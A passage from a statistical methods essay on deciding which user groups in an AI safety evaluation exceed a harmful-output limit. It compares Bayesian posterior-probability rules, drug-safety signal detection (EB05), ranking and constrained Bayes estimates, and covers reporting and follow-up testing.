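Another common rule flags a group when the lower end of its interval exceeds the limit. If the lower end is the 5th percentile of the posterior, this is the same as requiring P to be above 95%. That corresponds to a k of 1/19 in Austin's formula, so the rule makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Under the Gamma(1, 200) prior, a group with 80 outputs would be flagged only if at least six were harmful, and a group with a true rate of 4% has about a 10% chance of producing that many. The rule that treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm is almost the same as flagging a group when its *upper* bound, the 95th percentile, exceeds the limit.

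Posterior probabilities can also reveal failures that pooled estimates obscure. In one simulation by Richardson and colleagues, four neighbouring wards had twice the ordinary risk and about 22 expected cases each. The usual spatial model estimated their average relative risk at only 1.23, but a rule that flagged wards with more than an 80% chance of above-average risk caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary wards. No rule can make up for too little data, and an isolated ward with triple the ordinary risk but 0.84 expected cases was flagged only 8% of the time. A user group with 80 outputs would have even less data, with only 0.4 expected harms at the common rate.

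Ranking is a third option. Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) explain in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* that ranking raw estimates tends to put the noisiest units at the extremes, while ranking test statistics tends to put the most precisely measured units there. These three invented groups show both effects, with P calculated using the Gamma(1, 200) prior.

| Group | Harmful outputs | Direct estimate | Standard errors above 0.5% | P |
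|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 20 | 5% | 2.9 | 35% |
| Medium | 12 in 600 | 2% | 5.2 | 94% |
| Large | 60 in 8,000 | 0.75% | 3.2 | under 1% |

Ranking by the direct estimates puts the small group first because of one harmful output. Ranking by the test statistics puts the large group above the small one, although the large group's rate is almost certainly within the limit. Ranking by P gives the most useful order for follow-up. Lin and colleagues prove that ranking units by their probability of being in the worst tenth identifies that tenth with the fewest mistakes. With many units, this is nearly the same as ranking by the probability of exceeding a suitable threshold.

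Lin and colleagues warn that even the best rank estimates can be poor, so an evaluator who publishes ranks should also publish their uncertainty. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts*, a study of clinical trial sites, does this by reporting each site's probability of being among the K riskiest. Ranks are also a poor basis for raising alarms because they don't show whether a group exceeds the limit. An evaluator who always investigates the worst ten groups will raise ten false alarms when no group is failing and miss at least ten failures when 20 groups are failing.

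### Missed and delayed signals in drug safety

Drug regulators have long used a lower-bound rule on data much like an evaluator's. DuMouchel proposed the underlying method in *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) for a table of drugs and side effects with millions of cells, most of which contain zero or one report. The method compares each cell's count with the count expected if the drug and side effect were unrelated. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and a drug has 800 diagnoses, so the expected number of seizures is eight.

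The observed count follows a Poisson distribution, and the ratio of the true rate to the expected one has a prior that mixes two gamma distributions. Analysts usually report a signal when EB05, the 5th percentile of the ratio's posterior, is at least 2. Several centres of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use this method in routine surveillance.

Hauben and Reich (2004), in *Safety Related Drug-Labelling Changes*, tested the rule on 136 pairs of drugs and side effects that had led to new safety information on drug labels in 2001. They compared it with a simple ratio without shrinkage, which flagged a pair when the side effect's share of reports was more than twice as high for the drug as for other drugs and the difference was statistically significant.

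| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Signal from both rules | 40 |
| Signal from the simple ratio only | 37 |
| Signal from EB05 only | 0 |
| No signal from either | 59 |

Both rules detected 40 of the pairs, and the simple ratio detected 32 of these first. It was one year earlier for nine pairs, two to five years earlier for 18, and more than five years earlier for five. Some of the side effects that were missed or detected late were medically serious.

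Hauben and Reich's comparison does not isolate the effect of shrinkage, because they also adjusted the EB05 figures for age, sex and year. A label change does not prove that the drug caused the side effect. They looked only at side effects that had reached a label, so their comparison cannot measure false alarms. *Comparative performance of two quantitative safety signalling methods* reports that, in simulations, the simple ratio gave false signals at a rate of 1.1% and DuMouchel's method gave none. The study attributes part of the difference in the number of signals to the thresholds, which is encouraging because an evaluator can keep the shrinkage and lower the threshold.

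The right threshold depends on how many cells must be checked. In a table of a million drug–event pairs, a false-signal rate of 1.1% would mean about 11,000 investigations, but among 200 user groups it would mean about two. An evaluator who copied the EB05 rule would therefore accept its missed failures without needing its protection against false signals. A different rule would still miss some problems. *The Importance of Reporting Negative Findings in Data Mining* (2008) reports that the FDA issued a warning about pancreatitis in patients taking the diabetes drug exenatide, although none of four algorithms, including DuMouchel's, found a signal.

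### Showing how much groups differ

Readers will also want to know how much the groups differ, which pooled estimates understate. The expected spread of the true rates includes both the spread of the pooled estimates and the uncertainty that remains within each group, but a chart of pooled estimates shows only the first. If true rates follow the Gamma(1, 200) distribution, their standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, but pooled estimates from 80 outputs each have a standard deviation of only 0.27 points.

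The constrained Bayes estimates described earlier restore the missing part. Thomas Louis introduced them in 1984 for normal distributions and Malay Ghosh extended them in 1992. Torkashvand, Jafari Jozani and Torabi, in *Constrained Bayes Estimation in Small Area Models with Functional Measurement Error*, give the formula, which for many groups is approximately

constrained estimate = M + ν × (pooled estimate − M)

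ν = √(1 + average posterior variance/variance of the pooled estimates)

where M is the average pooled estimate. In the example ν is 1.87, so the estimate for a group with three harmful outputs rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, and that for a group with none falls from 0.36% to 0.23%. Among 200 such groups, about 3.7 will have true rates above 2%. Only 0.4 pooled estimates will be that high on average, compared with 4.7 constrained ones.

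Constraining the estimates raises their expected squared error by about 30%. Ghosh's *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992) lists finding the parameters above a cut-off among the method's uses. P is better for this in a safety evaluation because it lets the evaluator decide how much each kind of error matters. Constrained estimates belong in charts and in statements about inequality between groups, with a label that distinguishes them from each group's best estimate.

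### What the report should contain

The main table should let readers compare the testers' observations with the model's results. The rows below are invented and use the Gamma(1, 200) prior and the 20-to-1 cost ratio. For Group 3, the model at first gives equal weight to three sources of the same size, then gives the third no weight.

| Group | Harmful/graded, by source | Direct estimates | Source weights | Pooled estimate | P | Status |
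|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/80 | 3.75% | 100% | 1.4% | 69% | Flagged |
| 2 | 0/80 | 0% | 100% | 0.4% | 6% | Too little data to clear |
| 3, equal weights | 0/80, 0/80, 3/80 | 0%, 0%, 3.75% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.9% | 36% | Unresolved |
| 3, third source discounted | as above | as above | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.3% | 3% | Unresolved |
| 4 | 0/120 | 0% | 100% | 0.3% | 4% | Cleared |

Group 3 needs a flag if the sources are weighted equally but would pass if the third source is discounted. The evaluator should list every such reversal as unresolved, with both estimates and the reason for preferring one.

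Group 2 and Group 4 should have different labels. Neither had any harmful outputs, but only Group 4 had enough outputs to pass. If both were labeled "within the limit", a developer could improve its results by testing less.

The report should include raw counts, so that readers can apply a different limit, prior or cost ratio, along with a 95% interval for each pooled estimate, the design effects and the grader's error rates. NIST argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In this analysis, those assumptions include the prior on the group effects, the value or prior of τ, the shrinkage target and the cost ratio. The report should also give the date on which the evaluator chose the cost ratio, because an evaluator who has seen the results can choose a ratio that produces almost any number of flags. Readers also need the share of planted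 failures that the procedure found at each harm rate and sample size, so that they can judge how much weight to give a result with no flags.

### Choosing the next tests

Having a person check the flagged outputs is the follow-up that takes the least work, and Group 3 has only three to read. If all three are harmful, the evaluator should restore the source's weight and test the group again.

New outputs should go first to the groups with the highest P. In the case with five failing groups, the rule based on the two-rate prior flags about 16. Suppose the evaluator grades 200 new outputs from each flagged group, or 3,200 in all, and confirms a failure when at least four are harmful. This will confirm about four of the five failing groups and, on average, 0.2 ordinary ones, which is about 800 outputs per failure found. Testing the other 184 groups the same way would take about 36,800 outputs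 and find 0.8 failures on average, or about 46,000 outputs per failure.

If a false alarm wastes one such round of 200 outputs, a miss is as bad as wasting 20 rounds, or 4,000 outputs. By that measure, follow-up is well worth doing for the flagged groups and far from worth doing for the rest. Groups with lower failure rates need larger rounds, because a group with a true rate of 2% has only about a 57% chance of producing at least four harmful outputs in 200.

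Groups that are close to clearing come next, since 25 more outputs will clear most groups like Group 2. If the users in some groups are especially vulnerable or numerous, setting a higher k for those groups will move them up the list.

The evaluator should also spread some outputs at random across the unflagged groups, because the decision to leave them alone depends on the prior. If the common rate is 0.5%, about ten of 2,000 outputs should be harmful. Twenty or more would be strong evidence that failures remain among the unflagged groups.
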